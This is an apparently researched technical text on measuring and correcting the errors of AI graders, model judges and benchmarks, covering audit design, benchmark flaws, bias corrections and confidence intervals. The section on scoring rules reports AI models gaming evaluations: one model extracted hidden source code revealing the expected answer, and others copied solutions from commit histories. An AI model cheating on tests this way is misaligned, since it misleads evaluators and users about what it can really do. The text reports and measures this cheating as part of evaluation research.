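A small number of labelling errors can make a good verifier look bad. Suppose a verifier makes no mistakes on 1,000 answers, of which 950 are correct and 50 are incorrect, but experts mislabel 4% of each group at random. They label 38 correct answers as incorrect and 2 incorrect answers as correct. The verifier rejects only 48 of the 86 answers labelled incorrect, so its measured specificity is 56%. Labelling errors mainly distort the rate for the rarer class, because mislabelling a small share of the many correct answers can add almost as many answers to the "incorrect" group as really belong there.

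The usual remedy for labelling errors is adjudication, in which several experts label each item independently and a senior expert or a panel settles their disagreements. Some auditors save money by sending the panel only the items on which the verifier disagrees with the label. This biases the result in the verifier's favour, because the panel can correct labels that wrongly count against the verifier but never sees items on which the verifier and the expert made the same mistake. Auditors can estimate how common those shared mistakes are by also sending the panel a random sample of the agreements.

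It is sometimes possible to estimate error rates without any trusted labels, by looking at how often several graders agree with each other. Statisticians call this latent class analysis. In the simplest case there are three graders who make their mistakes independently, and each is equally accurate on correct and incorrect items. Graders 1 and 2, with accuracies a₁ and a₂, agree when both are right or both are wrong:

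A₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

If b stands for 2a − 1, this becomes 2A₁₂ − 1 = b₁b₂. The other two pairs give similar equations, and together they yield

b₁² = (b₁b₂)(b₁b₃) / (b₂b₃).

Suppose graders 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives b₁b₂ = 0.48, b₁b₃ = 0.32 and b₂b₃ = 0.24, so b₁² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64. If grader 1 does better than chance, b₁ is 0.8 and its accuracy is (1 + 0.8)/2 = 90%. The same steps, which require no labelled items, give 80% for grader 2 and 70% for grader 3.

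The method can also handle graders whose sensitivity differs from their specificity. With three graders, the unknowns are then each grader's two rates and the share of items that are correct, seven in all. The graders' verdicts supply exactly seven independent proportions, so the equations can still have a solution, but no data remain to test the assumptions behind it.

The assumption most likely to fail is that graders make mistakes independently. If graders 1 and 2 shared some of their mistakes and so agreed on 84% of items instead of 74%, the formula would give grader 1 an accuracy of 98% when it was really 90%. Model judges with similar training may well share mistakes, so an estimate based only on their agreement needs to be checked against at least a small sample of trusted labels.

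### Planted errors

Auditors can also create items with known answers. For example, they can reverse a comparison or delete a line in a correct program and see whether the test suite rejects the result. In a written answer, they can insert a wrong figure or remove a condition. The share of planted errors that the verifier rejects estimates its specificity. The only labelling needed is to confirm that each change made the item wrong, since some changes to a program don't affect what it does. Auditors can test proof tools in the same way by planting counterexamples.

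Planting errors is also a way to estimate how many natural errors a review missed. Suppose somebody plants 50 errors in a set of answers, and the reviewers find 40 of them along with 12 natural ones. If natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers caught about 80% of the natural errors too. The answers therefore had about 15 natural errors, and the reviewers missed about 3 of them.

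Natural errors may be harder to find than planted ones. The referees in Abouzaid and colleagues' study often reported that AI-written proofs set out the routine steps in meticulous detail and passed quickly over the most difficult ones. Some proofs cited papers that did not contain the claimed results. A reviewer who catches every altered sign in a routine calculation might still miss such a gap, so planted errors should resemble those the system actually makes.

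Deliberately changing the input can also reveal a model judge's biases. A judge that compares two answers may tend to pick the first, and a judge that marks single answers may tend to give longer ones higher marks. To test for position bias, the auditor presents the same pair in both orders and counts how often the preferred answer changes. To test for length bias, the auditor adds sentences with no content and counts how many rejections turn into passes. Neither test needs labels, because order and padding should make no difference, but neither detects mistakes that the judge makes regardless of order or padding.

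### Measured accuracy of model judges and answer checkers

Ravikumar compared a model judge with four text-matching programs on 201 titles. The annotator found that 129 were in the catalogue and 72 were not. The judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, looked at eight possible entries for each title and decided which one, if any, was the same item. The sensitivities and specificities below follow from the published precision and recall figures.

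| Method | Sensitivity (accepts titles in the catalogue) | Specificity (rejects titles not in it) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 0% | 0.00 |
| Exact match | 50% | 97% | 0.39 |
| Token-sort rule | 62% | 96% | 0.51 |
| Surface-form rules | 65% | 99% | 0.56 |
| Token-set rule | 95% | 51% | 0.51 |
| Model judge | 88% | 89% | 0.75 |

The token-set and token-sort rules have almost the same kappa but make opposite errors. The token-set rule accepts a title if it contains all the words of some catalogue entry, so a short entry can match many longer titles that don't exist. The token-sort rule also takes length into account and misses alternative names for real items. Ravikumar chose the sample partly by an earlier verdict on each title, so the percentages describe only these 201 titles. When Ravikumar weighted the results to represent the larger pool of 1,200 recommendations,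 the token-set rule overstated the share of real titles by about 10 percentage points, while the token-sort rule understated it by about 20 points and the model judge by 2.5.

F1, a common score that combines sensitivity with the share of accepted items that are right, would have been a poor way to choose among these methods. Accepting every item gave an F1 of 0.78, higher than the token-sort rule's 0.76.

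The judge's error rate also varied widely between catalogues, which the overall figures don't show. It was wrong on 2.3% of the film titles, 7.5% of the businesses and 21.8% of the toys, many of which are obscure products. Only three of the labelled film titles were missing from the catalogue, too few to give a useful estimate of the judge's specificity on films.

Ravikumar also checked whether the judge scored recommendations from its own model more leniently. Across all the catalogues it was no more lenient with them, and on toys it was somewhat stricter, but the toy comparison included only 14 of its own model's titles, too few to rule out bias in their favour.

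Choosing among eight entries is a fairly narrow task. On the mathematics problems in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the language model that checked answers passed about a third of the wrong ones, three times the share that Ravikumar's judge passed. Someone who wants to use a model judge for a new task therefore has to run a new audit rather than take its error rates from either study.

### Audits of three benchmarks

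The way auditors choose which of a benchmark's problems to examine largely determines which faults they find.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered the 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. About 36% of the 138 had tests that required details of the solution missing from the description. Another 19% had tests for functions not requested in the description. For example, one problem's tests covered all three bugs fixed by the original code change, but its description mentioned only one. A further 5% had other faults, so 59.4% of the audited problems were faulty in total.

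Selecting problems this way favours finding tests that are too strict, because tests that are too lenient tend to let models pass, and their problems are then less likely to enter the sample. The audit therefore gives no estimate of how often the benchmark accepts bad code. When OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, three experts checked each candidate problem, but their review missed at least these 82 faulty ones among the 500 kept.

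OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro used a different filter, an automated program that examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed a judgement before seeing the automated analysis, which identified 249 (34.1%). The published estimate of about 30% lies between the two.

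Nobody in this audit looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. If 10% of those were also broken, the engineers' figure would rise from 34% to about 40%. Checking a random sample of them would have shown how many broken tasks the filter missed. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents and researcher chose it in 4.1%.

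*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an informal post on the forum LessWrong, provides some outside evidence. It appeared the day after OpenAI first recommended the benchmark, and it reports an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from the model Claude, that found many of the tests too lenient. One task asked for a way to register without an email address, but the tests always supplied one. In another, the tests required the program to reproduce a bug. A commenter who had audited the whole set estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Neither audit was peer reviewed, but both point to serious faults that OpenAI's selection did not create.

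FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Epoch AI, the research organisation that built it, first estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. By October 2025, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%, and it used 10% as a cautious figure in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). In May 2026, Epoch announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, most of which it believed were real. After a human review, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026), which is 42% of the original 350.

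The October estimates covered only the three easier tiers, but the audit found errors in 43% of the problems in those tiers as well. The 2% estimate counted only errors that somebody had already noticed, so it was a lower limit and could be far below the actual error rate. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), all models scored higher on the corrected version, and their ranking stayed similar. The faulty problems had therefore mainly made models look weaker than they were.

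Epoch audited its own benchmark, FrontierMath, and its announcements mention no outside check of the corrections. Epoch discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it. OpenAI had an interest in the two coding benchmarks it audited, because it reports its own models' scores on them. An independent group could test the findings for all three benchmarks by relabelling a random sample of problems without seeing the original verdicts.

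### How a scoring rule can decide the result

It can be hard to decide what should count as a pass, because a model may produce the right output in a way the test's designers did not intend. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (the records of past code changes).

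METR (2026) detected cheating when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same controlling software.

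| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if those four tasks are left out. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so the rule for counting cheating decides whether these tasks lie beyond it. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's test suite take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, and leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long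 tasks.

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes tasks without cheating, which is what matters to someone who wants to rely on its work. But a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so this rule can understate its capability. Counting cheating as success can overstate capability, since finding a leaked answer does not show that a model could have done the work. METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond others of its time, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

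The estimates of 11.3 and 71 hours also depend on how well METR detects cheating, because it would count any cheating it missed as an honest success. METR says that OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but that the review did not change its conclusions.

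## Correcting a score for the mistakes of the grader

If a grader passes 660 of 1,000 answers, the raw score of 66% counts some wrong answers and leaves out some right ones. Once an audit has measured the grader's sensitivity and specificity, a short calculation turns the raw score into an estimate of the share of answers that are correct.

### From the true rate to the reported one

Let θ (theta) be the true success rate, q₁ the grader's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. Correct answers make up a share θ of the total and pass with probability q₁. Incorrect answers make up the remaining 1 − θ and pass with probability 1 − q₀. The expected pass rate p is therefore

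p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Suppose q₁ is 0.9, q₀ is 0.7 and 60% of the answers are correct. The correct answers contribute 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 to the pass rate and the incorrect ones contribute (1 − 0.7) × 0.4 = 0.12, so the raw score is 66%, six points too high.

The same grader could give a different system a raw score that is too low. False passes raise the score by (1 − q₀)(1 − θ), while false rejections lower it by (1 − q₁)θ. The two effects cancel when θ equals (1 − q₀)/(2 − q₀ − q₁), which is 0.75 for this grader. A system that is right 20% of the time would score 42%, and one right 90% of the time would score 84%.

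The grader's mistakes also make systems look more alike than they are. If the grader's error rates are the same for two systems, the difference between their raw scores is the true difference multiplied by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is called Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes correct and incorrect answers at the same rate. Here J is 0.6, so a real improvement of ten points shows up as six.

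Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

In the example, the corrected score is (0.66 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.36/0.6 = 0.60. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues proposed it for model judges. The formula recovers the score that the experts in the audit would have given, so any mistakes in their labels carry over into the corrected score.

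### How uncertain the corrected score is

The calculation above treats q₁ and q₀ as known, but an audit only estimates them. Suppose the grader marked n = 1,000 items, and the audit covered m₁ = 100 correct and m₀ = 100 incorrect ones. The delta method works out how far a small error in each estimate would move the result, then adds up the variances:

variance of θ ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J².

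The three terms in the bracket are 0.000224 for the graded items, 0.000336 for the specificity and 0.000324 for the sensitivity. They sum to 0.000884, and dividing by 0.6² gives 0.00246. The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.05, so the 95% interval is 0.60 ± 0.10.

Someone who ignored the grader's mistakes would report 0.66 ± 0.03. That interval is less than a third as wide as the corrected one, and it excludes the true value of 0.60. Grading more items would narrow it without moving it toward 0.60. More items would not narrow the corrected interval much either, because about three quarters of the corrected estimate's variance comes from the audit. Even with unlimited graded items, the corrected interval would be about ±0.08.

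Lee and colleagues use a slightly adjusted version of this interval that works better with small samples. In 10,000 simulated repetitions with the same grader, 1,000 graded items and 200 audited ones, it contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every rate they tried. The uncorrected interval almost never did, except at the few rates where the grader's two errors roughly cancel.

Dividing by J² makes the corrected interval very wide when the grader is poor. The next table keeps θ at 0.60 and uses the same sample sizes.

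| Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Raw pass rate | 95% interval for θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.60 ± 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.60 ± 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.60 ± 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.60 ± 0.38 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.60 ± 0.76 |

In the last row, the interval covers every possible success rate from 0 to 1. The formula is also unreliable there because the audit's estimate of J has a standard error of 0.07, so about one audit in thirteen would put J at or below zero. A negative estimate would reverse the direction of the correction, and an estimate of zero would leave it undefined.

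The estimator can also return impossible values. Ravikumar applied it to the share of recommended films that were not in the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. Ravikumar blames the specificity, which was estimated from only three labelled titles, but the sensitivity seems to have mattered at least as much. Based on the published figures, the judge appears to have made one mistake on 43 labelled films, wrongly rejecting one of the 40 that were in the catalogue, a false rejection rate of 2.5%. The judge had rejected only 0.6%, 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.7% of the four models' recommendations, so in three cases the correction subtracted more rejections than the judge had made.

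Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model judge labeled which of 65,704 pairs taken from reviews of scientific papers were similar. In an audit, the judge correctly rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 96.8%. The corrected share of similar pairs is therefore negative whenever the judge calls fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar, and the researchers set it to zero in those cases. But with only 94 pairs in the audit, the true specificity could be between 91% and 99%, so the true share could be small but positive where the reported share is zero.

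### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects a grader's pass rate without using the grader's sensitivity or specificity. The auditors have experts label a random sample of the items, then subtract the experts' pass rate on that sample from the grader's. They subtract this difference from the grader's pass rate on the remaining items.

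In the running example, an audit of 200 random answers would contain about 120 correct and 80 incorrect ones. The grader would pass about 108 of the correct answers and 24 of the incorrect ones, or 66% of the total, while the experts would pass 60%. Subtracting this six-point excess from the grader's score of 0.66 gives a corrected score of 0.60.

The tuned version, known as PPI++, starts from the experts' labels instead:

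θ = y + λ(p − pₐ),

where y is the share of audited answers that the experts passed, pₐ is the grader's pass rate on those same answers, and p is its pass rate on the rest. If the grader passed 70% of the audited answers but only 66% of the others, the audit sample was probably a little easier than average, and the formula lowers the experts' figure. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much. With λ = 1 the formula is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and with λ = 0 it ignores the grader. With m audited answers, the weight that gives the smallest variance is

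λ = [n/(n + m)] × θ(1 − θ)J / [p(1 − p)],

or 0.53 in the example. As J approaches zero, so does the weight, and a useless grader does no harm.

The variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) give the following 95% intervals for 200 randomly chosen audited answers and 1,000 others that only the grader marked.

| Method | q₁ = 0.9, q₀ = 0.7 | q₁ = 0.6, q₀ = 0.5 |
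|---|---|---|
| The 200 expert labels alone | ±0.068 | ±0.068 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±0.099 | ±0.75 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.065 | ±0.097 |
| Tuned version | ±0.056 | ±0.068 |

With the better grader, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than one made from the same expert labels alone, so the auditors would do better to ignore the grader's verdicts. The tuned version does gain precision from them. The auditors would need about 294 expert labels to reach ±0.056 without the grader, so the 1,000 verdicts add as much precision as about 94 more expert labels.

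Chen and colleagues prove that this order holds generally for large random audits. Rogan–Gladen is the least precise of the three methods unless the grader is perfect, and for pass-or-fail labels the tuned version reaches the smallest variance any standard method can achieve. In their simulations, the tuned version's intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than those of ordinary prediction-powered inference. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned ones.

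They also tried the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. The data had 414 to 494 comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and each of three rival models, and the researchers used 10% of the votes as the audit. The 90% intervals for Claude Opus 4's win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, 0.35 to 0.44 with prediction-powered inference and 0.27 to 0.30 with the tuned version. Without any judge, the usual formula would give an interval about 0.25 wide from the audit's human votes, about 45 per rival. The judges had a J of only 0.14 to 0.46, so even the best method could extract little information from their verdicts, and estimating the tuned version's weight from so few votes adds some noise.

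Lee and colleagues calculated how accurate a judge must be for the Rogan–Gladen estimate to be more precise than an estimate from expert labels alone. If the supply of graded items is unlimited and sensitivity equals specificity, both must exceed about 0.85. At 0.9, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is more precise when the true success rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, so whether a judge is worth using depends on the task.

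### Which items the experts should label

For the Rogan–Gladen estimator, auditors have to divide their labels between correct and incorrect answers. Lee and colleagues' rule sets the ratio of incorrect to correct at about

m₀/m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)].

In the running example this comes to 0.89, so 200 labels should split into about 94 incorrect and 106 correct answers, which is close to an equal split. The rule matters more when the system is strong. If 90% of answers are correct, the same grader passes 84%, and the rule gives about 50 incorrect and 150 correct answers. The interval is then ±0.084, compared with ±0.097 for an equal split, because most of the uncertainty now comes from false rejections. The rule is an approximation for graders whose error rates are both small.

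When the audit is a sample of the items to be scored, the judge's output can help choose the sample. Many judges give a score instead of a pass or rejection, so auditors can sort the items into bins by score, label some from each bin, and average the results with each bin weighted by its size. The sample then cannot contain too many high-scoring items by chance.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on three sets of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems whose answers people had checked against the cited evidence. They hid the human labels, revealed a quarter of them, and compared the estimates with the full set of labels. Ten bins, each labelled in proportion to its size, worked well. Without bins, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data and nearly three times as high for one of the question-answering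 systems. With bins, the best possible linear correction of the kind used in prediction-powered inference reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%, because binning had already used most of the information in the scores.

In theory, auditors can reduce error by labelling more items in bins where the answers vary. The best allocation, named after Jerzy Neyman, is proportional to a bin's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its true labels. For two bins of equal size, one with 50% correct answers and the other with 98%, it would assign about 78% of the labels to the first. Auditors don't know these standard deviations before the audit, so Liu and colleagues estimated them from the judge's scores. The effect on the 19 systems ranged from a 50% reduction in error to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the judge gave one bin scores close to 1, although people accepted only 77% of its answers.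 The rule therefore cut that bin's share from 25 labels to five, when more labels would have exposed the judge's mistakes.

Other studies also found that proportional allocation is hard to beat. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) used 200 labels to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with bins based on the model's confidence. The typical error was 2.46 percentage points with proportional allocation and 2.41 with the ideal allocation. Giving every bin the same number of labels raised the error to 4.56 points, more than the 2.8 expected from a random sample without bins. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), a rule that learned where to audit as labels arrived needed 10.4% fewer labels than auditing every item with equal probability. Auditing the items on which several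 judges disagreed did markedly worse than equal probability, perhaps because judges can agree on a wrong verdict.

Using an early batch of labels to decide how to allocate the rest can also distort the confidence interval. When Liu and colleagues did this for the question-answering systems and then pooled both batches, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

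### Using one audit for several models

Expert labels are expensive and developers release new models often, so it would be useful to audit a grader once and correct every later score with the sensitivity and specificity measured in that audit. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen estimator allows this if the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on the new model as on the one used in the audit. The new model can be much better or worse than the earlier one. Later papers examine how often the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same and what happens when they do not.

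Suppose the auditors measured the grader's sensitivity as 0.9 and its specificity as 0.7 on model A, which is right 60% of the time. Model B is right 80% of the time, and the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on its answers. Model C is right 55% of the time, but its wrong answers are more persuasive, so the grader's specificity falls to 0.5 while its sensitivity stays at 0.9. The last two columns give the estimates based on model A's audit.

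| Model | True rate | Specificity | Raw pass rate | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The results for model B confirm Lee and colleagues' claim. Rogan–Gladen gives the exact answer, because the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models. Prediction-powered inference gives an estimate eight points too low, because it subtracts the six points by which the grader overstates model A, when the grader understates model B by two. Fiedler (2026) proves in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the tuned version is also biased when it uses another model's audit, unless its weight is 1/J, which makes it identical to the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

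Model C shows what happens when the error rates differ. Rogan–Gladen puts it ten points ahead of model A when it is really five points behind. If Δq₁ and Δq₀ are the new model's sensitivity and specificity minus the audited model's, the error in the estimate is

[θΔq₁ − (1 − θ)Δq₀] / J,

with θ for the new model and J for the audited one. For model C this is 0.45 × 0.2/0.6 = 0.15. Dividing by J magnifies the mismatch, so the correction does most damage when the grader is poor. An audit of model C's own answers would have given 0.55 with either method.

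Fiedler found a similar reversal with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two small models with similar accuracy, answered MMLU-Pro questions. Two judges marked the answers from each model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed. On biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge Mistral Large passed only 74.6% of Gemma's correct answers, compared with 98.8% of Qwen's.

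| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's audit for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate audits | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered, separate audits | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared audit made a wrong conclusion worse and still let it appear statistically secure. Separate audits removed the false certainty, but the only method that got the direction right overstated the difference, and its interval narrowly missed the true value. Some of the judge's apparent error may come from the study's design, because the judge assessed whether the reasoning was sound, while the reference standard recorded whether the final letter was right. When the judge rejected a lucky answer for its bad reasoning, that counted as an error.

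Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. A clear difference, as in biology, rules out a shared audit, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that a shared audit is safe. On mathematics questions, with about 430 audited per model, the interval for the difference in J was −0.25 to +0.02, which includes zero. Yet the shared Rogan–Gladen correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, when the models were practically equal. The check also requires expert labels for every model, which is much of the work a shared audit was meant to avoid.

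A judge can treat two models differently without knowing which is which. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) study agents, models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. They cite an earlier analysis, which they did not rerun, in which three judges recognised 84–88% of successes when the record of actions was short but only 18–48% when it was long. An agent that takes more steps would therefore get a lower score for the same work. In a simulation of four such agents, partly based on real data, using the same correction for all four never produced the right ranking in 250 attempts, and the resulting 95% intervals contained the true rate less than 2% of the time.

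One possible remedy is to measure the judge's error rates separately for each kind of record and apply the rates that match each agent's work. Ameur and colleagues simulated this with 48 categories based on length, task type and tool use. With 600 audit labels, the categories with enough data covered only 21% of the new agent's work, and the average error was 19 points. With 4,800 labels, the average error was still nearly 8 points. When they instead had experts label a random 12% of the new agent's own records and used a method closely related to prediction-powered inference, the average error was about 2 points.

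## How uncertain a measured success rate is

Even if the grader makes no mistakes, a test score only estimates the system's success rate, because the test contains a small share of the questions the system could face. Another test of the same size would probably give a somewhat different score. The size of the difference depends on the number of questions, how closely they are related, and whether the system gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question.

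### Intervals for a short test

Suppose a model answers 47 of 50 questions correctly, a score of 0.94. The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the score and the true rate, is

√[p(1 − p)/n] = √(0.94 × 0.06/50) = 0.034.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured rate, from 0.874 to 1.006. The upper end is impossible because no success rate can exceed 1. If the model had answered all 50 questions correctly, the standard error would have been zero, and so would the width of the interval.

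The trouble comes from calculating the standard error at the observed score. The Wilson interval, published in 1927, instead considers every possible true rate θ and keeps those that satisfy

|0.94 − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √[θ(1 − θ)/50].

These values range from 0.838 to 0.979. The interval extends further below the measured rate than above it because scores vary more when the true rate is 0.84 than when it is 0.98.

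A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior. If the prior treats all success rates as equally likely, 47 successes and 3 failures turn it into a Beta(48, 4) distribution, whose middle 95% is a credible interval from 0.838 to 0.978. This is almost the same as the Wilson interval, but here the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside, given the prior. An engineer who also counted 15 successes in 18 attempts by an earlier version would get an interval from 0.82 to 0.96. Including those earlier attempts is reasonable only if the earlier version is a good guide to the new one.

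The choice of interval matters most when a strong system is tested on few questions. If a model's true success rate is 0.94 and many teams each test it on 50 questions, the usual 95% interval contains 0.94 only about 81% of the time, while the Wilson interval contains it about 97% of the time.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, drew 100 true success rates at random from the whole possible range and simulated 200 tests for each, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. The usual 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time on 100-question tests and less often on shorter ones. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also did badly. Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true rate about as often as stated at every test length. On a real 20-question benchmark about using software tools, some of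 the usual intervals extended past 100% and others had zero width.

The simulations favour the Bayesian method somewhat, since they drew the true rates from the same flat distribution that the method used as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated mostly strong or mostly weak models while keeping the flat prior, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the usual ones. They accept that the usual formula works for tests with thousands of questions, but argue that nobody can easily tell in advance how many questions are enough, and that the alternatives take no more effort.

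### The benchmark and the questions it represents

A score of 94% can describe how well a model does on a particular set of 50 questions or on all questions like them. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the first quantity benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report published as NIST AI 800-3.

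The two quantities need different standard errors because a score varies for two reasons. Some questions are harder than others, so the score depends on which ones are in the test. A language model may also answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Let V be the variance of the model's success rate from question to question, and W the average variance between its answers to the same question. With n unrelated questions and K runs of each, the standard errors are

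generalized accuracy: √[(V + W/K)/n],

benchmark accuracy: √[W/(Kn)].

The second formula has no V term because the questions are fixed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a case where the model's success rates on individual questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. For a test of 100 questions, the 95% intervals would be as follows.

| Runs of each question | Generalized accuracy | Benchmark accuracy |
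|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±9.8 points | ±8.0 points |
| 4 | ±6.9 | ±4.0 |
| 10 | ±6.2 | ±2.5 |
| Unlimited | ±5.7 | 0 |

Repeated runs can eventually establish the model's accuracy on this benchmark, but not its generalized accuracy, meaning its accuracy on similar questions. After a few runs, the budget is better spent on writing more questions. An evaluator who treated ten runs of 100 questions as 1,000 independent results would report a margin of ±3.1 points, half the correct width for generalized accuracy. Errors of this size may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small.

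Some evaluators try to remove the variation between runs by setting a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. Miller advises against this unless people will use the model at that setting. In a true-or-false version of the example above, the model would then always get right a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always get wrong one it used to get right 40% of the time. W falls to zero, but V rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the test is no more precise than a single run at the normal setting.

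Keller and colleagues also use generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the abilities of several systems and the difficulties of the questions together. In a simple version, the probability p that a system answers a question correctly follows

log[p/(1 − p)] = ability − difficulty,

and the difficulties come from a bell curve. Each system's results then help to show how hard the questions are, which can narrow the intervals for the others. The gain depends on the added assumptions. If a question is hard for one system and easy for another of similar ability, this simple version will misdescribe both. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data.

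The NIST team tried the approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, the mixed models gave about the same accuracy estimates on GPQA-Diamond as simple averages, with narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A company could therefore truthfully report that its model scored higher than a rival on the benchmark without good evidence that it would do better on similar questions.

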